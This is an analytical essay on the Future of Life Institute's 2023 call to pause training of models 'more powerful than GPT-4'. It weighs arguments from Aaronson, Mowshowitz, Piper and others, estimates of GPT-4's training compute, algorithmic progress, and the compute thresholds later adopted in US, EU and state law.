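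The programmer Eric Raymond, commenting on the same post, raised the harder problem that some groups would claim to have stopped but carry on in secret, so a moratorium would favour the most secretive. Large training runs are harder to hide than most research because of the equipment they need. But FLI was still asking governments to build the tracking that would expose a secret run, so it could not have relied on that tracking for a pause that began immediately.

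Even if Mowshowitz is right, his argument picks out a stage of development and would support a limit at any size.

### Agreeing before it matters

According to Mowshowitz, the physicist Jess Riedel argued that anyone who wants labs to coordinate later should get them to start now, even if it is in some sense too early. A commenter on Aaronson's post compared this to testing a sprinkler system before the building is on fire.

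In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it believed the labs would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, they and government experts prohibited certain kinds of experiments and wrote rules that allowed the rest to go ahead.

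Asilomar is a good precedent for a temporary halt that ends in shared rules. The letter's other examples of paused technologies fit less well: human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that people pass to their children), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. Few people expected the halt to eugenics to be temporary, so a reader could reasonably wonder how temporary FLI's pause would be.

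Mowshowitz saw another purpose in the choice. He was very confident that FLI had deliberately combined worries about jobs and propaganda with the worry that AI might wipe out humanity, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for both. FLI did not confirm his reading.

Practicing a pause would have been just as useful one model earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with another supporter, Jim Babcock, that people who wanted slower progress should have said so sooner.

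### Time to study GPT-4

The anonymous signatory Aaronson quoted had written papers on ChatGPT's safety that GPT-4 made obsolete, and he wondered whether GPT-5 would do the same to his papers on GPT-4. Aaronson had the impression that FLI mainly wanted researchers to spend the six months understanding existing systems, with legislation a secondary aim. FLI also asked labs to turn to improving those systems, which supports his impression.

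In *Is it time for a pause?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) called this moment "an obvious golden age for alignment work", meaning research on making AI act as people intend. She thought models had finally become powerful enough for useful experiments on understanding them, changing their behaviour and noticing when they deceive. Of all the reasons for the line, this comes closest to favouring GPT-4 in particular, because researchers would have learned less from the same experiments on GPT-3. But her prediction of a lot of progress was for five years of such work.

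The reasoning can also justify training models beyond GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A lab could therefore argue that it would learn more about safety from GPT-5 than from GPT-4.

### OpenAI's "at some point"

OpenAI published that document in February 2023, and FLI quoted its sentence about limiting the growth of compute. Just before that sentence, OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later in the year. Just after it, OpenAI asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one, and said major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

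OpenAI named no date, model or amount of compute for any of this. It came closest in a later passage about AI that can speed up its own development, where it said developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

FLI agreed with OpenAI about the kind of limit but said the time for it had already come. It also wanted a stricter limit. OpenAI had described a cap on how fast compute grows, which would still let each model be somewhat larger than the last, while FLI wanted no one to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had also argued that people and institutions adapt better to AI that arrives gradually, which counts against a pause if a larger jump follows it.

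OpenAI's phrase let the company decide when the point had arrived. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do an excellent job on climate change at some indefinite time and carries on as usual until then. He asked whether the oil company's profits would lead it to wait for a final proof of crisis that would never come. If he is right, even a somewhat arbitrary line set by outsiders may be better than one the company keeps putting off.

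OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, eventually said something close to what FLI had wanted to hear. On 6 September 2026, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

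FLI's supporters can point out that this took three and a half years, while its critics can answer that OpenAI trained several stronger models before its chief scientist thought the pace was becoming irresponsible.

### An illustrative calculation

A person can want a pause without believing that the next model is dangerous, and a small calculation shows how. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a danger point, an amount of training compute at which a model first becomes able to cause a catastrophe, and that it is equally likely to lie in each of the next five tenfold scale-ups. The first scale-up then carries a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. If that one turns out to be safe, the danger point must lie in one of the other four, so the next carries 25 per cent. Once every earlier step has proved safe, step n carries a chance of

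1 / (6 − n).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation, assuming only a 50% chance that the danger point lies in these five steps.

| Tenfold scale-up | Danger point certainly within the five | Even chance that it is within the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 14% |
| 5 | 100% | 17% |

Someone who accepts the middle column thinks the next model is probably harmless, but they can still think a one-in-five chance of catastrophe is far too high.

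The same person would have been nearly as worried before OpenAI trained GPT-4. If GPT-4 was a tenfold step, there were then six steps ahead instead of five, so the chance at GPT-4 was one in six, or about 17 per cent. If a 20 per cent chance justifies stopping before GPT-5, it is hard to see why a 17 per cent chance would not have justified stopping before GPT-4.

The chance rises to 100 per cent only because of the assumption that the danger point exists and lies within five steps, which many of FLI's critics would dispute. In the last column the chance rises much more slowly, because the probability that the five steps contain no danger grows with each safe step, from 50 per cent at the start to 83 per cent after four. People who are reassured by a run of harmless models and people who become more nervous can therefore both be reasoning correctly.

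A pause also does nothing to reduce the 20 per cent risk if the lab waits six months and then trains the same model with the same safeguards. Suppose instead that six months of work would halve the danger of whichever step comes next. As seen from today, doing that work before the first step or before the third would remove the same 10 percentage points of risk, because each step has an equal share of the danger.

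So on these assumptions, the timing of the pause makes no difference. An early pause is better if its benefits last, for example if safeguards agreed in 2023 protect every later step. A later pause is better if researchers learn more from stronger models, or if the labs will agree to only one pause.

### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson asked the signatories whether their reasoning would have applied to any new technology, such as the printing press or radio. He also asked why the pause should last six months and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Finally, he asked whether people who had just been ridiculing GPT could consistently call it a threat to human existence.

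His question about other technologies is a fair challenge to the calculation, since anyone can imagine a danger point for anything. A commenter answered with an imaginary history of radio in which ten vacuum tubes pick up signals from anywhere on Earth, a hundred pick up the thoughts of mammals, and a month later a thousand transcribe everyone's thoughts. The commenter would have paused that kind of radio because it was improving quickly with no visible limit and its inventors did not understand it. Another commenter, Gabriele, who had signed the letter, compared AI to nuclear physics and genetic engineering and said he would have advised a moratorium on both of those too.

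Mowshowitz firmly said no, because his concern was human extinction. He admitted that FLI had made this position harder to defend by writing that labs should develop powerful systems only once people were confident the effects would be positive, a standard few inventions could have met. He would have asked labs to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before deploying it.

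The replies about the pause's length were more about politics than safety. Mowshowitz thought that six weeks would achieve nothing and that nobody would agree to six years. Yevgeny Liokumovich, who had signed, conceded that six months was too short for much progress on alignment, but thought it might be long enough for the leading labs to show that they could hold back together despite the money at stake. He also thought it mattered that OpenAI was ahead, because he considered it more conscientious than many of its rivals. FLI wrote in its FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

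The economist Tyler Cowen objected that temporary government programmes often become permanent. Mowshowitz replied that the pause was not a government programme. That was only partly true, because FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

Aaronson's question about resuming is the hardest for FLI to answer. FLI wanted protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not describe a test that GPT-5 could pass. Mowshowitz worried that this burden of proof came close to a ban in practice. His own condition was highly robust checks showing that labs were nowhere near dangerous thresholds. Aaronson noted that Yudkowsky's followers had a clear answer, which was to resume only when people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do nothing bad.

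Liokumovich suggested something in between. He was prepared to wait 10 or 20 years for progress on alignment, but he would find scaling past GPT-4 more acceptable once labs had a way to make decisions together and an independent committee oversaw them. This treats GPT-4 as a limit to be lifted once certain institutions exist, which may be the most useful way to understand FLI's line. FLI did list the institutions it wanted, but it didn't make the end of the pause depend on them.

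Aaronson's last question is a problem for those who feared GPT-4 because it was unreliable, since a successor might make fewer mistakes. People like Mowshowitz, who was impressed by GPT-4 and worried about what would follow, don't face this problem.

Other signatories were not strongly committed to the GPT-4 threshold. Mark Gubrud found it hard to see how GPT-4 or "even GPT-7" would hurt anyone if it only completed text, and he expected no moratorium. He signed because the letter gave the public a chance to debate how to govern AI. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim wanted democratic oversight of AI but wrote that he would not have chosen a six-month moratorium to achieve it.

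Aaronson did not sign, but he said that one major human tragedy actually caused by a generative AI model might change his mind. He could imagine a story that began with the training of GPT-5 and ended with the death of all life, but he thought it had too many gaps, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity.

Waiting for a tragedy puts the line later than FLI did and has the advantage of being based on evidence. It works if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from. A commenter pressed him on why strict non-proliferation should not already be the default if AI might eventually need the safeguards nuclear weapons have.

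### Waiting for a more dangerous model

Piper thought it was most important to pause when the next model would be powerful enough to "obsolete humans entirely", and then to take as long as necessary. Many people building AI expected a system that would transform the world within three to five years. She thought that was probably too soon, but suspected such a system would arrive within 15 or 20 years.

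She was less opposed to FLI's line than this suggests. In an ideal world, she wrote, people would pause after GPT-4, test it thoroughly, train a slightly bigger model, then pause and test again, and so on. She doubted that a single six-month pause would lead there. If the labs went straight back to building stronger models afterwards, people might conclude that the pause had been for show. She preferred that labs commit to outside audits of each new generation of models for dangerous abilities. She also wanted audits and oversight in place before labs trained dangerous models, partly because a pause is hard to enforce.

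Her later line would sacrifice fewer benefits if the danger is far away, since labs could keep building useful systems in the meantime. But someone has to recognise the model just before the brink, which she called harder and more complicated than pausing now. In the illustrative calculation, that person would have to know which of the five steps contains the danger. Audits might reveal this, but ARC's tests of GPT-4 gave little assurance about a much larger model. A model could also help someone cause a catastrophe long before it made people obsolete. A line drawn at obsolescence may therefore come too late for the more ordinary dangers.

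Piper also objected that FLI's line might restrain only OpenAI, since most labs could not have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 within six months. OpenAI's rivals could spend the pause rushing to train models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then feel pressure to plan an even larger run than before. She wanted a policy that burdened every lab. She also mentioned reports that Elon Musk, one of the signatories, was working on a competitor to OpenAI, though she did not think this fully explained his support.

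The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up. Mowshowitz added that a lead was not worth much if a six-month pause could erase it.

### What labs would do during and after the pause

Matthew Barnett, who studies the pace of AI progress, objected on Twitter that a ban on large training runs would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips and methods would keep improving while the runs stayed the same size, creating unused potential known as a hardware overhang. Once the ban ended, labs could immediately train far larger models than before, and safety researchers would lose the chance to test their ideas on a series of gradually stronger ones. Barnett feared that a long ban could end abruptly, for example because of a war.

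How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose, again for illustration, that the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year. A six-month pause would double the size of the next step, while a five-year pause would multiply it by about 1,000. That supports Mowshowitz's reply that an overhang is a real concern for long pauses but hardly one for FLI's six-month pause. Overhang is a more serious objection to the longer pauses that Liokumovich was willing to accept.

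In the comments under Piper's post, a reader summarised another of Barnett's points, that the world can manage only so many delays and might do better to use them when systems are close to being seriously dangerous. This is the strongest argument for a later line, because it grants that pauses are useful. Riedel would answer that the number of possible delays can grow, since labs that have stopped once may stop more easily again. Nobody had evidence on this in 2023. Another reader of Piper's post doubted that GPT-5 would threaten human survival and did not think that practice at pausing was enough to justify a bad policy.

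Mowshowitz had predicted that OpenAI would use its computers for something else during a pause, and OpenAI's own figures from 2026 suggest that he was right. In August of that year, the company moved its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model into more secure computing environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web reported that the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI was restricting itself, so other labs might behave differently, but a limit on one class of model need not reduce the total amount of AI work by much.

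Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, has since considered a much higher line. In *Keep the Future Human*, he illustrated how governments might halt dangerous AI with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on a training run, 400 times the compute Google used for PaLM. A lab can check before training whether it would exceed this limit, which it can't do with "more powerful than GPT-4."

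## What did "more powerful" mean when GPT-4's training compute was secret?

A lab that wanted to follow the letter had to know which property of its next model to compare with GPT-4's. "More powerful" could mean that the model did more tasks or did them better, had more parameters, or took more compute to train.

The letter's wording best fits "more powerful" in the sense of more capable, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was worried about what AI systems could do, but FLI's FAQ had shifted to defining the term by size and then by compute. In its April paper for policymakers, FLI described its targets as the most "resource-intensive" experiments, those seeking to scale up "the size and general capabilities" of the strongest systems. A lab couldn't use that description to decide whether the pause covered a model with more of one property and less of another.

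### Ability, size and compute

People feared what a new model might be able to do, but nobody can measure that before training. At that point the model's parameters are random numbers and it can do nothing. The lab knows only the model's design, the training data and the computing budget. Even OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered only its loss and some coding results.

A lab could instead have tested its model at intervals during training and stopped once it matched GPT-4. That would have required an agreed set of tests and a rule for combining the scores. GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on one mathematics contest, but nobody doubted that GPT-4 was stronger. A model that beat GPT-4 at programming but did worse in law would have been harder to rank. A lab using this method would also have spent most of its budget before learning that it had to stop.

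Parameters are easy to count before training, but they are a poor guide to ability. A lab could have trained a model smaller than GPT-4 on far more text, just as DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. The count is also ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which may use only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can plan it before a run and check it afterwards. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a simple example of the calculation. Pre-training took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, and the developers assumed that it ran at 21 per cent of that speed. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by the effective speed gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the later stages of training bring the total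 to 5.7 × 10²².

Compute is only a proxy for ability. Among the models that the research organisation Epoch AI has tracked, those trained with the most compute have not always performed best.

### What OpenAI left out

To compare a model with GPT-4 by size or compute, a lab also needed GPT-4's figure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

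In its newsletter of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute remarked that OpenAI had departed from the norm by giving no details about GPT-4. It did not mention that, without those details, the pause it was requesting had no measurable limit.

Although GPT-4's training compute was secret, Inflection, an American start-up, later announced that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of that amount, a claim that outsiders could not check. Epoch AI's list of large models puts that share at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inflection had reported using 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much.

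### How Epoch estimated GPT-4's compute

Epoch has two main methods for models whose developers do not report their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The one it prefers is to count the operations, using the rule of six times the parameters times the tokens. For GPT-4 that was impossible, because OpenAI had published neither number. The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time in seconds.

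Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch estimates utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. This method requires few assumptions when a developer reports its chips and training time. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an earlier system, ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of work on one type of chip, so Epoch had to assume only the utilisation and the number format to estimate 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

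Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, relying on secondhand reports for the number of chips and the length of the run. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives 2.15 × 10²⁵ and describes a run of 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100s. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would have done about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the newsletter's total implies a utilisation of 42 per cent, which is plausible. Both estimates may rest on the same leaks, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

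If the reports are right about the chips and the training time, the remaining error from utilisation is small, since 30 per cent would give 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 50 per cent would give 2.6 × 10²⁵. Otherwise, the estimate could be far off. Epoch names GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which means the true value should lie within a factor of 31 either way, with 90 per cent confidence. Taken literally, that gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is less than a third of what Google used for PaLM, which is hard to believe given how much better GPT-4 performed. The factor of 31 applies to the whole grade, and Epoch did not calculate it for GPT-4 specifically. In its list of large models, Epoch gives the same estimate the milder label "Low-precision".

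People who relied on public trends had guessed lower. Before the release, one forecaster predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-4 on 2,000 to 15,000 chips, using 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forecaster's *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* says the FLOP figure was probably too low by about a factor of two. Epoch's current estimate is nearly four times that figure.

FLI used Epoch's work almost at once. A chart in *Policymaking in the Pause* shows GPT-4 using an estimated 700 per cent more compute than Google's Minerva, the next-largest model (eight times as much), and 7,000 per cent more than GPT-3 (71 times as much). Since GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, a 71-fold increase puts GPT-4 at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. FLI credited the calculation to Ben Cottier of Epoch and noted that OpenAI had not released official figures.

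So by 12 April, FLI had a number it could have put in its request, with a warning about the uncertainty. Instead, it left the matter to governments and recommended national AI agencies based on a model by the economist Anton Korinek. In that model, the agency would set the threshold for oversight, for example by compute or by the number of people a system affects.

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute was eight times Minerva's, so a lab planning a run twice the size of Minerva's could be fairly sure it was below GPT-4, even if the true figure was a third of the estimate. OpenAI knew its own figure. The secrecy therefore mattered only to other labs that were about to train at around GPT-4's scale, and there were very few of those in March 2023.

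### Who was bound

Based on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, a rival would have needed about 11,000 A100s training one model for the full six months to go beyond GPT-4, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. The lab would have needed to own or rent the chips already and have its software ready.

Kelsey Piper suspected that the line might restrain only OpenAI. In a thread quoted in the comments under her post on Planned Obsolescence, Matthew Barnett argued that a moratorium would reduce OpenAI's lead and so probably give the company more reason to cut corners. He also thought that limits on scale would lead more firms to compete below the limit, because better methods kept making powerful AI cheaper to train.

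Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch estimates that its training took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch also calls this estimate low-precision, and Google has not published the dates of the training run. But if the run lasted about as long as GPT-4's and Google then spent some months testing the model, much of it would have fallen between March and September 2023. In that case, FLI's pause would have stopped or delayed Google's most important model.

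Epoch's figures for other early rivals are lower. Inflection reported 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵. Both companies could have gone ahead if "more powerful" meant more training compute, but if it meant greater ability, Anthropic would have had to ask whether its model might outperform GPT-4 despite using less compute.

### Altman's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter by video at an MIT event on 13 April 2023. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time." In that sense, he said, the letter was "sort of silly" (Gizmodo). The published letter does not mention GPT-5.

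Altman agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, according to Business Insider, and pointed to the months OpenAI had spent studying GPT-4 before its release. He also complained that FLI had focused on the wrong thing, because the letter left out other things OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues", as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

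Sam Altman was right that the letter lacked technical detail about the line, but the most useful detail was GPT-4's training compute, which only OpenAI could have supplied.

If Altman's statement about GPT-5 was true, a six-month pause would have required little change from OpenAI. The company could also have easily shown good faith by publicly promising what it was already doing. Altman made no such promise. "For some time" was a prediction with no date, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify it. FLI had asked for a "public and verifiable" pause because a company can reverse a private decision to wait whenever a competitor acts.

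"We are not training GPT-5" is also narrower than "we are not training anything more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo later in 2023. Epoch estimates that training it took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, but both estimates are too uncertain to tell which model used more. If GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-4, it would have broken a limit on ability, but we could not tell whether it had broken a limit on compute.

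The later record is nevertheless consistent with what Altman said. OpenAI's next models in Epoch's list are GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, almost two years after the letter, and used an estimated three times as much compute as GPT-4. Between earlier generations, OpenAI had increased compute by around a hundredfold.

### The same ability for less compute

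A fixed compute limit also loosens over time. Researchers keep finding better designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways to train, so each year a lab needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, put this algorithmic progress at about threefold a year in AXRP's *37* (2024), a podcast interview.

His example was Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who had just retrained GPT-2 with modern techniques. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost about $100,000 to train in 2019, and he matched it for about $700. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 140 in five years, or 2.7 a year. Some of the saving came from cheaper and faster chips, so the drop overstates the contribution of better methods. It still gives a sense of how quickly an impressive result can become cheap.

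If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a lab can match a run of size C with

C / gᵗ.

The table uses an assumed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and 2023 methods as the starting point. It applies Sevilla's rate and, because the true rate is uncertain, a rate twice as fast.

| Years later | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
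|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10²² |

After two years at the slower rate, a lab could match GPT-4 with a little less compute than Google had used for PaLM. At the faster rate, it would need about as much as DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. After three years, the compute needed at the two rates would differ by a factor of eight, so even a regulator who knew GPT-4's training compute could not say exactly what limit would stop labs from training equally powerful models.

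Better training methods could have mattered even within FLI's six months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a rival training with the same compute in September 2023 would have had 13 more months of improvements to use. If those improvements cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, the rival's model would have been as good as one trained in 2022 with about 3.3 times GPT-4's compute. At a sixfold rate, the multiple is about seven. The rival would have respected a limit on compute and still built a more powerful model than GPT-4. This assumes that it knew all the best methods, but OpenAI did not publish its own.

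Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a compute cap that governments would lower over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. FLI did not need a falling cap for a six-month pause, but anyone who wants to keep GPT-4's level of ability as a long-term limit does.

### What counts as training compute now

GPT-4's scale soon stopped being exceptional. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 there were more than 30. In 2024, developers announced about two a month. Epoch's detailed list names 33 models from a dozen companies in the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Epoch's estimates for 14 of them are higher than its estimate for GPT-4. It could not estimate the compute for eight others, and it found another 22 models that may have passed 10²⁵.

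Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre then operating could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A site that Microsoft is building in Wisconsin should be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

The change in how labs use their compute complicates FLI's line more than the growth in compute does. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). No earlier numbered GPT model had used less than its predecessor. The reason was a change in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Until then, most language models had needed about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September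 2024, researchers developed ways to use post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling the compute for this kind of post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling the compute for pre-training.

In Epoch's hypothetical example, a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch warned that the tenfold saving was a rough estimate from limited data and varied with the benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thought that, under pressure from competitors, the company lacked the time and the high-quality data.

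If a lab cut the pre-training compute of a model like GPT-4.5 tenfold, from an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 6.4 × 10²⁴, and added a small amount of post-training, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The resulting model would perform as well as the larger one but fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A lab can also move compute from training to use. A reasoning model spends more compute on each answer, which a limit on training does not count. This also makes one of Epoch's methods for estimating training compute unreliable. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch normally fits a curve to each benchmark, using scores from models with known compute, and estimates how much training compute a model with a given score would have needed. When Epoch tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not try the method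 on OpenAI's o1, because o1's scores also reflect the compute it spends while answering.

Another problem, which Epoch also raises, is whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training text. If it doesn't, a lab can pass much of the large model's ability to a small model whose official training compute is low.

Scale still matters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the race to scale up pre-training was not over, though it connects many people's disappointment with GPT-4.5 to a wider belief that adding compute to pre-training was no longer worthwhile. Epoch similarly expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because labs were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

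### The numbers that governments chose

Governments took up the idea of a compute threshold within a year of the letter, but for a different purpose. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small model of that kind might still be dangerous. It also covered very large computing clusters, whatever their use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

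The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model and assess and reduce the risks, among other duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the EU set a lower threshold than the United States and imposed more extensive requirements. Developers have had to comply since August 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly addresses the problem that efficient training can produce a powerful model with less compute.

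In the United States, compute thresholds remain in state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts compute from fine-tuning and other later changes to a model as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

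Neither the executive order nor the AI Act mentions GPT-4. On Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the EU's threshold is about half that amount and the American one is nearly five times as high. When negotiators settled the European number in December 2023, GPT-4 and the newly announced Gemini Ultra were almost the only models above it, and no known model had reached the American one. It is reasonable to infer that the EU wanted to include models like GPT-4 and that the White House wanted to start with the next generation. This is uncertain, because both numbers are round powers of ten and the people who chose them faced the same secrecy as everyone else. If GPT-4's true figure lay towards the bottom of Epoch's widest range, it would have fallen below the EU threshold.

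The letter may have had nothing to do with either number. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and researchers already had compute records and scaling laws to work from. FLI was one of several voices asking governments to watch large training runs.

### A filter or a limit

FLI wanted labs to stop at the line, but these laws let them continue with added duties, such as testing the model and reporting accidents. An imprecise threshold does much less harm when it only triggers duties. If a regulator sets it too low, a developer has to run some unnecessary tests on a harmless model, whereas a ban set too low would have kept a lab from training that model at all.

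Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examined what such thresholds should be for, since governments were adopting them faster than scholars were studying them. They cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concedes much of this, noting that a model's abilities are an imperfect guide to the risk it poses and that its training compute is an even less direct one. The paper still defends compute as a first way to identify models that need scrutiny, because it is relatively easy to measure. Tests of the model's abilities would then determine whether the developer needs stronger safeguards.

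*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes the same view, and calls thresholds simple and clean but imprecise. When it appeared in February 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model above that threshold, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch projected from current trends that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

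This growth is a reason to raise a compute threshold, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If a threshold is meant to catch only the handful of models at the frontier, governments must keep raising it, or it will cover hundreds of models. If it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, they must keep lowering it, because that ability needs less compute each year. At threefold progress a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have had to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by 2025 to catch the same abilities. California's law requires officials to review the definition of a frontier model every year, but a review does not settle which of these aims to follow.

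"More powerful than GPT-4" has the same ambiguity. Someone who feared abilities just beyond GPT-4's would want the line to stay at that level of ability even as the compute needed to reach it fell, while someone who feared each step to untested abilities would want the line to rise with the strongest model already tested. The two lines would have been nearly the same during a six-month pause, so FLI did not have to choose between them.

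## What did the models after GPT-4 show?

No company released a model that outperformed GPT-4 overall during the six months that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted labs to pause. A pause that began on the date of the letter would have ended in September 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024.

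### What labs were training in 2023

Release dates understate what the pause would have affected, because labs finish training a model months before they release it. Google may well have been training Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the summer of 2023. Anthropic gave August 2023 as the cut-off for Claude 3's training data, so it cannot have finished training Opus before then. It may have done most of the work after FLI's six months were over. OpenAI was not training GPT-5, if Sam Altman's statement in April was true. The pause would probably have delayed one or two very large training runs.

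Opus scored higher than GPT-4 on the index but, by Epoch's estimate, used less training compute, so the pause covered it only if "more powerful" meant better performance rather than more compute.

Kelsey Piper worried in 2023 that OpenAI's rivals would spend the pause catching up, and FLI answered that six months was too short for that. FLI seems to have been right, since the rivals worked without a pause and still took about 11 months to pass GPT-4. But GPT-4's long lead also supports Piper's complaint that the line would have restrained OpenAI and hardly anyone else.

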